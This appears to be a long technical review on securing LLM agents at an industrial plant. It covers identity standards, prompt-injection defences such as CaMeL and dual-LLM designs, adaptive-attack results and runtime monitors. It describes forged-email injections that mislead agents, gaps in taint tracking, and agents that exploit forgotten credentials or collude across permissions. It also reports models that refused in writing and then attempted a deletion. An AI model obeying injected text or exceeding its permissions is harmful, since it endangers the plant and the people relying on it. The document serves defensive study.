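The Chinese series GB/Z 185 starts with the problem of how agents from different companies can recognise each other, which NIST has postponed. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a registration service first verifies an agent, then creates an account, assigns the agent a unique identity code and issues credentials. The service can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

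The parts after the overall architecture follow the order in which two agents would need them:

| Part | What it specifies | Use in buying a seal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Identity codes and how to assign and manage them | The supplier's sales agent has a unique code |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | The plant's agent checks that the sales agent is genuine |
| 4 | Descriptions of what agents can do, and their registration and updating | The sales agent's description lists quotes for pump seals |
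| 5 | Discovery | The plant's agent finds the sales agent |
| 6 | Interaction in pairs, groups or a mixture of both | The two agents discuss price and delivery |
| 7 | The architecture, process and data formats for calling outside tools | The plant's agent calls an ordering tool |

The two agents have to authenticate each other before they interact. This would stop an impostor who merely uses the supplier's name, but not someone who has taken over the supplier's real agent, since that agent would present valid credentials.

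The ministry's account gives far more detail about which agent is acting than about whom it is acting for. It describes access control based on agents' credentials, but it does not describe a token that names the supervisor or a rule that a sub-agent must have less authority than the agent that called it. A plant that used the series would probably have to add these itself.

Central registration could also work badly for short-lived agents. If the plant's agent starts a sub-agent for two minutes to compare prices, registering it may take longer than the job. The Coalition sees the same drawback and suggests another approach for unregistered agents. Each request carries a signed, time-limited statement of who the agent is and what it is requesting, and the receiver grants limited access by default, such as read-only.

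### The IEEE projects on connections

Three IEEE projects address similar topics, but none has published requirements yet. One, P3945.1, covers how agents from different makers work together in a factory. Its scope includes exchanging messages, advertising and discovering abilities, and coordinating work, with defined levels of interoperability and conformance tests. Another, P3945.2, covers an agent's access to data, tools and control systems, with the goal of "secure, interoperable, and auditable interaction".

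The plant would benefit if P3945.2 required every interface to a control system to have separate read and write permissions, but its scope doesn't mention this.

The last project, P3931, concerns directories of agents. IEEE's *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability* will define a machine-readable description of an agent, interfaces for registering, updating and revoking entries, and ways to search and rank agents. It will also define ways to detect misleading or malicious descriptions. Identity frameworks and systems for scoring trust are outside its scope.

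That exclusion matters when something goes wrong, because removing the purchasing agent from a directory stops others from finding it there but may leave it with a working password for the ordering tool. The plant would have to cancel the password separately. Descriptions have a similar limit, because they cover what an agent can do, which may differ from what it is allowed to do.

### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

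The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) gives them a common way to work with each other. The Chinese ministry cites the lack of international agreement on either protocol as one reason for GB/Z 185. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the Chinese series introduces its own Agent Interconnection Protocols.

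Kim (2026) notes in *2026 IAM Trends* that MCP's authorisation builds on OAuth 2.1. The ordering tool can therefore ask for a limited token where it might otherwise have needed the supervisor's password. MCP also includes elicitation, which lets software ask the user for more information during a task. This is useful if the agent can't tell which of two seals the supervisor wants, but the same mechanism could ask for her password. NIST points out that the protocol's text warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but whoever builds the plant's system still has to prevent that use.

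The plant has to set the limit on how much a technician may spend, because neither protocol can determine it. A token can carry the limit, but the tool has to enforce it. The Coalition recommends a gateway wherever an agent connects to tools through MCP or to other agents. The gateway accepts the agent's credentials, applies the organisation's rules and passes on only a narrower, delegated credential. An agent's use of MCP is therefore weak evidence in a safety case unless the plant also shows which requests its gateway and tools refuse.

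### What a safety case can use

Good identity and delegation support three claims that engineers can test.

| Claim | A test at the plant | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The plant can tell which agent placed an order and for whom | Place orders for two people and compare the records | Several agents share one account |
| The agent can't place orders outside its task | Replace the model with a program that tries to | A forgotten key gives wider access |
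| The plant can cut the agent off within 15 minutes | Revoke its permission in the middle of a job and time its last successful call | A tool never checks for revocation |

The second claim needs the most care because, as NIST warns, an agent may find abandoned credentials that give it more access. The intersection rule covers only the credentials that the plant knows about, so an inspector should also look for working keys in the files and logs that the agent can read.

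Identity can also show whether the safety case's evidence still applies. If someone replaces an agent's model after testing, the agent may keep its name and credentials but behave quite differently. For agents that need higher assurance, the Coalition would tie identity to a signed list of the approved code and model, and have software verify that the running system matches it. An agent that failed this check would lose the ability to take high-impact actions. An approved model could still make bad decisions after passing the check.

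The Coalition's draft is a little unclear about how long an identity should last. Its summary proposes a short-lived identity, while a later section recommends a persistent one that lasts for the agent's whole lifecycle. The plant could reasonably give the maintenance agent a lasting identity, so that engineers can follow its history, and give each running copy a temporary one, so that they can tell which copy and version placed an order.

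### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate authority can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The technician's purchase of a €240 seal through the agent is a simple case. The intersection rule solves it because the tool checks the technician's permissions as well as the agent's.

The rule helps much less when the person giving the task has the authority but somebody else misleads the agent. Suppose the supervisor asks for a seal, and an attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox writes that a new model has replaced the usual one. The new model costs €260 but can't withstand the chemical in the pipe. The agent orders it, and it leaks a few weeks later. The order passed every check because the supervisor may buy seals, the agent may order them, the task called for one, and the supplier and price were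 within the limits. The records also correctly show who ordered the seal and for whom.

If the token had specified the exact part from the plant's own records, the tool would have rejected the substitute. Defining the task more precisely leaves less for a misleading email to change, but it also makes the agent less useful, because a supervisor who has to specify the part, supplier, price and delivery date has done most of the work herself. Fixing the part number in advance is well worth the effort for a seal that holds back a dangerous chemical, but probably not for a box of gloves.

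Several agents can also combine permissions that the plant meant to keep apart. The Coalition's list of threats includes two agents that pass data or requests between them and together do something neither could do alone. At the plant, the agent that reads emails might not be allowed to order parts, but it could pass the false part number to the agent that is. Checking each agent's identity would not reveal the problem, since both are genuine and each stays within its permissions. The plant would have to trace where the part number came from and stop outsiders' text from controlling what the purchasing agent buys.

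The agent can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. It might choose an approved supplier that is €20 cheaper but takes three weeks to deliver, leaving the pump to run on a worn seal in the meantime. The supervisor could revoke the agent's permission as soon as she noticed, but she would still have to find a replacement seal.

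## Keeping untrusted input away from consequential actions

A forged email can lead an agent to do harm without exceeding anyone's permissions, as in the order for the wrong seal. Architects therefore also restrict what can happen after an agent reads text from outsiders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, one that could damage the system or its surroundings.

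Two requests to the plant's agent show how the designs differ. In the first, the supervisor asks it to copy delivery dates from today's supplier emails into the work orders. In the second, she asks it to propose a pump setting that suits the new seals. Both times, the supplier emails include the forged one, which says to raise the pump setting because the new seals supposedly tolerate 12 bar.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

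Web developers once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a form could become a command to the database. They solved it with parameterised queries, where the program fixes the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text, so the database can only treat that text as data.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A database language has a grammar that lets software distinguish commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that models don't separate commands from data well enough to be useful and that neither prompting nor further training reliably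 solves this.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) points out that agents use natural language for input, control logic and messages between their components. This makes them especially exposed. The supervisor's request and the supplier's email reach the model as one long text. The software can label the email as only data, but the label is also text, and the model may ignore it.

### How filtering and training have held up

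*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get around a model's rules). Some reword the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, and others filter out suspicious text. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

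With two of the prompting defences, attack success was as low as 1% on the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work. Against adaptive attacks, it was above 95%. A low score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence for a safety case. The adaptive-attack rate doesn't predict how often a real supplier's email would fool an agent, since the testers had large computing budgets and chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

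Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. Attacks hidden in coding material succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts. But 63% is far too high for anything that controls a pump, and an attacker using a supplier's mailbox can send a hundred emails. Filters and training are worth having because they reduce the number of incidents, but the plant needs something else to limit the damage.

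### Limiting access and isolating execution

Least privilege, the simplest such limit, protects the first request as long as the component that reads emails can't propose pump settings. It helps much less with the supervisor's second request, because that task needs both the email and the pump tool.

A network allowlist, or list of approved destinations, could stop an email from getting the agent to send the plant's drawings to a stranger's server. It wouldn't stop a bad pump proposal, because the pump system is inside the plant's network and has to be on the list. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft on industrial control systems, includes guidelines on zero trust, which means checking every request, even those from inside the network.

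Isolated execution means running an agent's code in a sandbox. Suppose the agent writes a short program to pull dates from a supplier's spreadsheet, and hidden text in the spreadsheet corrupts the program. In a sandbox with no network connection and no access to other files, the program can do little damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent where possible, but note that a database agent can still leak information through the charts and answers it is supposed to produce. At the plant, a false pressure limit can likewise leave the sandbox as an ordinary result.

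### Fixing the plan before reading the email

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. The most restrictive is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results. This prevents text in a supplier's email from influencing the model, but it also means the model can't do anything with the email.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it opens anything untrusted. For the delivery dates, it would plan to read the emails, extract each date and write it into the work order. The forged email can't add a step that touches the pump, though it can still supply a false date. But the plan for the second request already includes proposing a pump setting, so the email can supply the number.

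Security engineers call the protection in the first case control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can't change which tools run or in what order. It doesn't cover data flow, the values passed to those tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) classifies AgentDojo's 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so keeping the plan fixed should by itself defeat the attack in about two-thirds of the pairs.

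### Separate models for planning and reading

The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model receives the supervisor's request and can call tools, but never sees the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, such as DATE. The privileged model uses only the variable names in its tool calls, and the software inserts the values when a tool runs.

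A variant called map-reduce gives each document to its own isolated model and restricts what that model may return. If 40 emails arrive, 40 isolated models could each return one date, and software would reject anything that isn't a date. A malicious email could then corrupt only its own entry. But a format check can't catch a false value in the right format, such as a wrong date.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

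CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Garby and colleagues describe how it works. For the plant, the steps would be:

1. The privileged model reads the supervisor's request and writes a Python program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
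4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers, and carries the tags over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the plant's policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write out the rule behind systems of this kind. Each value has a label, either T for trusted or U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U. A value z computed from x and y gets the label

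ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y,

which is U if either input is U. A call to a tool goes ahead only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every argument i.

Here ℓ is the label of the context in which the agent decided to make the call, ℓ_i is the label of argument i, and each π is the least trusted label that the policy accepts. Suppose the plant's policy accepts only T for a pressure. The 10 bar limit on the plant's data sheet is labelled T, and the 12 bar in the email is labelled U. If the program averages them, the result of 11 bar is also labelled U, so the interpreter rejects the proposal.

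The tags for permitted readers combine by intersection. If purchasing and maintenance may read a quote, and maintenance and engineering may read a drawing, only maintenance may read a summary of both.

The table compares the designs on the two requests, assuming the plant uses each one alone.

| Design | Copying delivery dates | Proposing a setting for the new seals |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or training | Probably no proposal, but no guarantee | May well propose 12 bar, since the figure looks like ordinary data |
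| Least privilege | No proposal if the email reader lacks the pump tool | Proposes 12 bar, because the task needs the tool |
| Network allowlist or sandbox | Doesn't stop a proposal through a permitted tool | Doesn't stop it either |
| Plan fixed in advance | No proposal, but perhaps a false date | Proposes 12 bar |
| Separate models | No proposal, but perhaps a false date | Proposes 12 bar |
| CaMeL with a policy on pressures | No proposal, but perhaps a false date | Blocks 12 bar or asks a person |

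### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that no email can cause a tool call that the policy forbids, as long as the system around it is set up correctly and its other assumptions hold. This is a stronger claim than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to the email.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL treats the user, the planning model and the tools as trustworthy. A supervisor who pastes the supplier's email into her own request would therefore make the attacker's text trusted. CaMeL also depends on correct labels and policies. For example, if someone copies the supplier's figure into the plant's data sheet, the 12 becomes trusted.

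The interpreter must also track every way one value can affect another, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in this tracking. In one, inserting an untrusted value into fixed text makes the result trusted, so the 12 could lose its tag when the program builds the sentence "Set the pump to 12 bar". In another, the interpreter updates a variable's tag only when the program changes the variable, so a variable that stays the same can reveal a secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated other leaks and called for a formal proof as future work.

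CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent harm from text that people read. If the supervisor asks for a summary of the day's emails, the summary may accurately include the supplier's claim that the seals tolerate 12 bar. An operator who believes that claim can then raise the pressure himself.

### CaMeL in tests

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent. They also cite tests of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

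Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent of their own. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model, they found:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policy checks off | 66.7% | 1 in 240 runs |
| CaMeL with policy checks on | 37.5% | None in 231 runs |
| Randori | 75% | 2 in 432 runs |

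With so few tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates are roughly 20 to 27 percentage points, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL without checks is weak evidence of a real difference. The drop when the checks are turned on is more convincing because a second model, MiMo-v2.5, fell from 70.8% to the same 37.5%.

The policy checks stop only one more attack in 240, and the plant would have to give up many tasks to use them. With the checks off, CaMeL still fixes its plan first and keeps untrusted text away from the planner, which seems to have been enough to stop nearly all of these attacks. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark. An attacker who knew the design would target the values inside the plan, as the forged email does with the supervisor's second request, and the policy checks protect those values.

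### Newer designs

Randori keeps its policy checks on but lets the planner endorse particular untrusted values before seeing them. Garby and colleagues wrote its interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it tracks values correctly. Both successful attacks involved a task in which the agent had to read a file and pay whoever it named. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, but the planner had already endorsed the file, so the payment went through. Removing endorsement stopped the attack, but the agent also completed fewer tasks (62.5% instead of 75% with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus). At the plant, a planner that endorsed the supplier's pressure limit would likewise let the 12 through.

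Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Prudentia on an earlier Microsoft system called FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid steps the checks would block. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action. On WASP, a benchmark of browsing tasks, attackers hijacked the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never hijacked Prudentia. But those tasks were easy to protect, because an agent can comment on a post or vote for it without reading what strangers have written there.

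Agents that operate a computer through its screen are much harder to secure in this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planner writes a complete plan with branches for what might appear on the screen. The design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Misleading images could still steer the agent down the wrong branch, and policies were little help because what a click does depends on what is on the screen. A plant that wants to control pump settings by policy should therefore give its agent a specific tool for proposing new settings and not let it operate the control-room screen.

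Two other papers extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with injections that pass between agents. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies don't naturally express rules about a whole run, particularly rules that something must eventually happen. For example, the plant might require every order to shut a cooling valve to be followed by an order to reopen it.

Narisetty and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test of Progent. On a weak open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. This is modest evidence, because they tried only one kind of adaptive attack and work for a company that builds agent-security tools. They note that nobody has yet tested these designs with the kind of broad adaptive attacks that broke the filters. The designs will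 probably do better than the filters, because an attacker has to get past ordinary software as well as fool a model, but no test yet exists to support that claim in a safety case.

### The controls that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten technical controls without sorting them by kind. Only some concern an agent's components, connections or access rights.

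| Control | What it recommends | Architectural? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Limit access to what the task needs | Yes |
| 1.2 | Use infrastructure once and then discard it, and keep agents to intended channels | Yes |
| 1.3 | Tell agents clearly what the task is and where its limits lie | No, it is text for the model |
| 1.4 | Find and restrict ways for agents to persist or communicate without permission | Partly, because finding them is analysis |
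| 1.5 | Use a network allowlist and a monitored gateway | Yes |
| 1.6 | Write a policy on how to respond to incidents, with automated enforcement | Partly, because enforcement needs a component |
| 1.7 | Build ways to block, contain or stop an agent quickly | Yes |
| 1.8 | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses | No, it is a design assumption |
| 1.9 | Test the controls with people and AI systems before use | No, it is testing |
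| 1.10 | Follow good engineering practice | No, it is a process |

Four of the ten are clearly architectural and two partly are. These six would limit the harm a misled agent could do, but none separates planning from reading or tracks where a value came from. An agent could follow all ten and still propose 12 bar, because proposing settings is part of its job. The document is about agents that exceed their instructions with no attacker involved, so the gap is understandable, but a plant that relied on the document alone would be poorly protected against forged emails.

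NIST's draft catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, could help the plant describe the threat. It sorts attacks by when they happen in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The forged email arrives while the agent is in use. Its sender wants to corrupt the agent's output, can control some of what the agent reads, and needs to know little except that the plant has an agent. An earlier edition covered indirect prompt injection and the limits of each countermeasure, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. NIST says the new edition concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them.

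### What these designs cost

Kolluri and colleagues report that policy checks reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Prudentia's results partly support this, since a planner that knows the rules can often find a permitted way to complete a task. But in the banking results, two different models both scored 37.5% with CaMeL's checks on, which suggests that the policies ruled out many of the tasks however capable the model was.

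Setting up the labels and policies also takes work, because the plant has to decide how far to trust each source, which can be hard to judge. A technician's note in a work order looks like internal data, but the technician may have copied it from a supplier's email. Mistakes can be hard to spot because the deployed form of FIDES, as Narisetty and colleagues note, treats data with no label as trusted. CaMeL also requires rewriting existing agents, while Progent can sit between an agent and its tools without changes to the agent.

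Some systems save work by having a model write the policies. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a second model derives them from the user's request. However, the safeguard then depends partly on a model again. If that model also reads tool results, as Progent's does when it updates its rules, an attacker could influence the policy.

The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text has to shape the plan. Suppose a supplier recalls a batch of seals and sends a list of ten inspections, with a different follow-up for each result. A planner that can't read the notice won't know which work orders to write. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant rarely needs to plan from untrusted text, which is true for simpler tasks such as copying delivery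 dates.

With FIDES, the planner can read a supplier's recall notice, but a person must then approve each consequential action. With Prudentia, someone can instead endorse the notice once, which would replace ten approvals with one. Safety then depends entirely on that one decision, and a forged notice could look exactly like a real one. Before endorsing the notice, an engineer at the plant should phone the supplier on a number from the plant's own records.

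## Runtime monitors and fallback to a safe state

If an engineer endorses a forged recall notice, the agent may follow it without breaking any rule about what it may read or do. The plant then depends on a runtime monitor, which checks the agent's actions as they happen and can block an action or replace it with a safer one. The plant's hard-wired trip is about as simple as a monitor can be.

### The Simplex architecture

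Engineers often have to rely on components that they can't verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more painkiller after surgery. Nobody can prove that the patient will press it sensibly, but the infusion pump still has to be safe. The Simplex architecture deals with this problem in three parts:

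1. An unverified controller does the work.
2. A verified monitor checks whether the system is still in a region from which it can recover.
3. A simple, verified controller takes over near the edge of that region.

Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but proven correct. The surrounding software lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, however the fast program works, and Sha notes that even a person could replace the fast program.

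Checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, but a flight controller's command is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. The Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the aircraft could still recover after the command. On the Boeing 777, the backup controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

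Engineers using Simplex have to verify that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs on time and works despite every fault they have assumed possible. A monitor at the plant would fail the first test if the agent could edit the monitor's pressure limit.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, turns this idea into an architecture standard for unmanned aircraft. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the standard back to Simplex, a name that dates from 1998. The standard is mainly meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state, whereas the standards for AI agents mostly put security or interoperability first.

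F3269 calls the unverified part the complex function and requires four verified parts around it:

- The input manager checks incoming data and flags impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees.
- The safety monitor detects behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state.
- The switch passes on the output of exactly one controller at a time.
- The recovery function is the simple controller, and an aircraft may have several.

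These parts need as much assurance as the job they protect. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function's job calls for the highest level, these parts must reach it too.

The standard defines a safe state as a condition in which the system is within acceptable limits. This doesn't have to mean a standstill, which would be a poor choice for an aircraft in flight. Designers set an outer bound that the system must never cross and an inner threshold at which the recovery function takes over. They also have to work out where the protection applies:

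protected region = where a monitor can detect trouble ∩ where a recovery function can handle it

They may use the system only inside that region. Detecting a dangerous pressure is no help if the fallback can't bring it down.

In one of the standard's examples, the unverified component is the pilot of a US Air Force F-16. When a system on the aircraft detects an imminent crash into the ground, it takes control, steers clear and then gives control back to the pilot.

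F3269 recommends but does not require an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a monitor that keeps interrupting a good controller could still conform. The standard is also meant to let designers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the certification, which would suit AI agents because their models change often. But according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the conditions for resting a safety case on the monitor alone have not been stated precisely, and a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. At the plant, engineers could underestimate the fastest possible pressure rise if they relied on the old agent's records, because a new agent might change the setting more abruptly. An estimate based on the pump's maximum output would avoid this problem.

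### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the plant lets the agent set the pump pressure itself, without an operator accepting each change. A simple controller stands by to bring the pressure back to 6 bar. Unlike the trip, it keeps the pump running, which matters if the pump also cools a reactor. It has to take over early enough that the pressure never reaches 10 bar:

margin ≥ worst-case rate of approach × (sampling time + switching time + response time)

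With invented figures, the pressure rises by at most 0.05 bar per second. The monitor reads its sensor every 2 seconds, switching takes 1 second, and the simple controller needs 10 seconds to stop the rise. The margin is

0.05 × (2 + 1 + 10) = 0.65 bar,

so the monitor must act by 9.35 bar. The result depends heavily on the worst-case rate:

| Fastest rise | Margin | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|
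| 0.05 bar/s | 0.65 bar | 9.35 bar |
| 0.2 bar/s | 2.6 bar | 7.4 bar |
| 0.4 bar/s | 5.2 bar | 4.8 bar |

The last row is unworkable because the pump normally runs at 6 bar, so the agent would never be in control. The plant would need a faster fallback. Cutting the response time from 10 seconds to 3 would raise the switching point to 7.6 bar.

Sensor error also reduces the margin. If the sensor may read 0.2 bar too low, the monitor must act at a reading of 9.15 bar. If the sensor reads 2 bar too low, a monitor set to 9.35 bar would not act until the true pressure reached 11.35 bar, and only the trip, which has its own pressure switch, would protect the pipe. F3269 requires designers to quantify the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

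### What changes for language-model agents

The calculation works because pressure is measurable and changes at a limited rate. Most of the agent's work involves no such quantity. For example, a single work order can send a technician to open a pressurised pipe without any reading first approaching a limit.

Many of the rules also depend on what an instruction means. "Never send anyone to open a pipe under pressure" is clear to a person, but software has to infer that "replace the seal on line 4" involves opening a pipe. A monitor on an ordinary controller usually enforces limits on the system's state, while a check on meaning remains probabilistic. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes checks on agents' changes to cloud systems, makes a similar distinction.

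Finally, there may be no safe state to return to after an agent takes an irreversible action. For example, if an agent emails a plant's drawings to a stranger, a backup controller cannot retrieve them.

Simplex still suits work with a measurable limit. In *GURU* (2026), a rules engine chooses between learned agents and validated tools, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for machines that contain large pretrained models. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models' advice to industrial plants, also treats the model as untrusted but does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

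It is less clear how well the idea works for other tasks. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven models on four tasks. When asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun", several models refused in writing, then read the database and tried to delete the record anyway. When asked to calculate an average profit, some found the answer and then repeated the calculation until they ran out of turns.

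Yu and colleagues propose a Simplex-style layer that compares an agent's stated intention with its actions and stops endless repetition. In a simulation on recorded runs, the layer caught the violations with no false alarms. The evidence is weak because only one of the tasks was harmless, the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the layer never ran alongside a live agent.

### Written rules checked by code

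Code can enforce a rule well if the rule is precise and all the information needed to check it is available before the action. Koch applies these tests, among others, to a purchasing agent. The rule "Purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval" passes easily. "Supplier rankings should be fair" doesn't, so Koch leaves it to careful design, audits and human review.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that checks each action in three steps. Software first extracts the actor, the proposed action and what it would affect. A logic engine outside the model then compares these with the rules. Finally, ordinary software runs the action or sends the agent a refusal. AgenticRei also refuses the action if the engine crashes, times out or finds no matching rule. In preliminary measurements the check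 took under 10 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 13 seconds in the pump calculation.

Some rules concern a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential drawing and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing both in that order could leak the drawing. A monitor enforcing such rules has to examine the record of the whole run, and results so far are mixed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general-purpose rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in a benchmark called STAC and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. The rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs.

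Suppose the plant's agent does 1,000 tasks a month and attackers interfere with ten of them. At these rates, the monitor would catch seven attacks and raise about 290 false alarms. Only one alarm in 42 would be real, so staff would probably start ignoring them.

Better records may help. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same two benchmarks, finds that the value of this kind of monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rules can express. For instance, a rule against using suppliers' figures as pump settings is useless if the record doesn't show where each figure came from.

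Rules written in code give the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) says this of its own rules and recommends testing them on scenarios that other people have written. An agent may also get around a rule against a tool call by running a script that has the same effect. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, where they are harder to get around.

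Blocking actions doesn't necessarily make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks before each action could raise task completion by stopping mistakes that would have silently corrupted the records a task relied on. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested such checks on another benchmark and found no significant effect. The two results are compatible, since a check makes a difference only when the agent tries something that the rules forbid but the tools would allow.

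### Proofs about rules and actions

A proof can sometimes cover every sequence of actions, which testing can't do. With *Tether* (2026), a user states what a set of rules must guarantee, such as that secret data never reaches the agent. A language model then tries to write a proof that this holds for runs of any length, or to find a possible counterexample. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

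Proofs can also cover several agents acting at once. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, considers two agents with a shared budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, so if each sees only its own accounts, together they can exceed the budget by $5,000. In Sterling's design, the agents only propose purchases, and a central program that sees the whole budget accepts or rejects each one.

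Sterling proves that the declared limits hold whatever the agents propose, even under prompt injection. The proof doesn't cover a badly chosen limit. If the plant's engineers entered 12 bar for a pipe that can withstand only 10, the program would enforce the 12 bar limit.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, whose rules can trace information from one agent to another. Such a rule could catch a false part number that an agent reading emails passes to an agent buying parts.

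### A second model as judge

A second model can apply rules that code can't, such as one that depends on whether a work order involves opening a pipe. But a forged email may fool it too, and general-purpose models are not very good monitors. Koch cites the WebGuard study, in which leading models without special safeguards predicted the outcomes of web actions with less than 60% accuracy and spotted fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones.

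The table gives figures for some of the main systems. Those for AgentSpec, Agent-C, VeriGuard and ShieldAgent come from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), and those for ToolSafe come from Koch. The figures aren't comparable because developers usually introduce such a system with their own benchmark, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* points out.

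| System | How it decides | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Written rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response | Prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of coding cases and every hazardous action in tests with embodied agents |
| Replay of recorded runs | General rules about sequences of actions | Flagged about 70% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs |
| AgenticRei | Logic engine outside the model | Decided in under 10 milliseconds |
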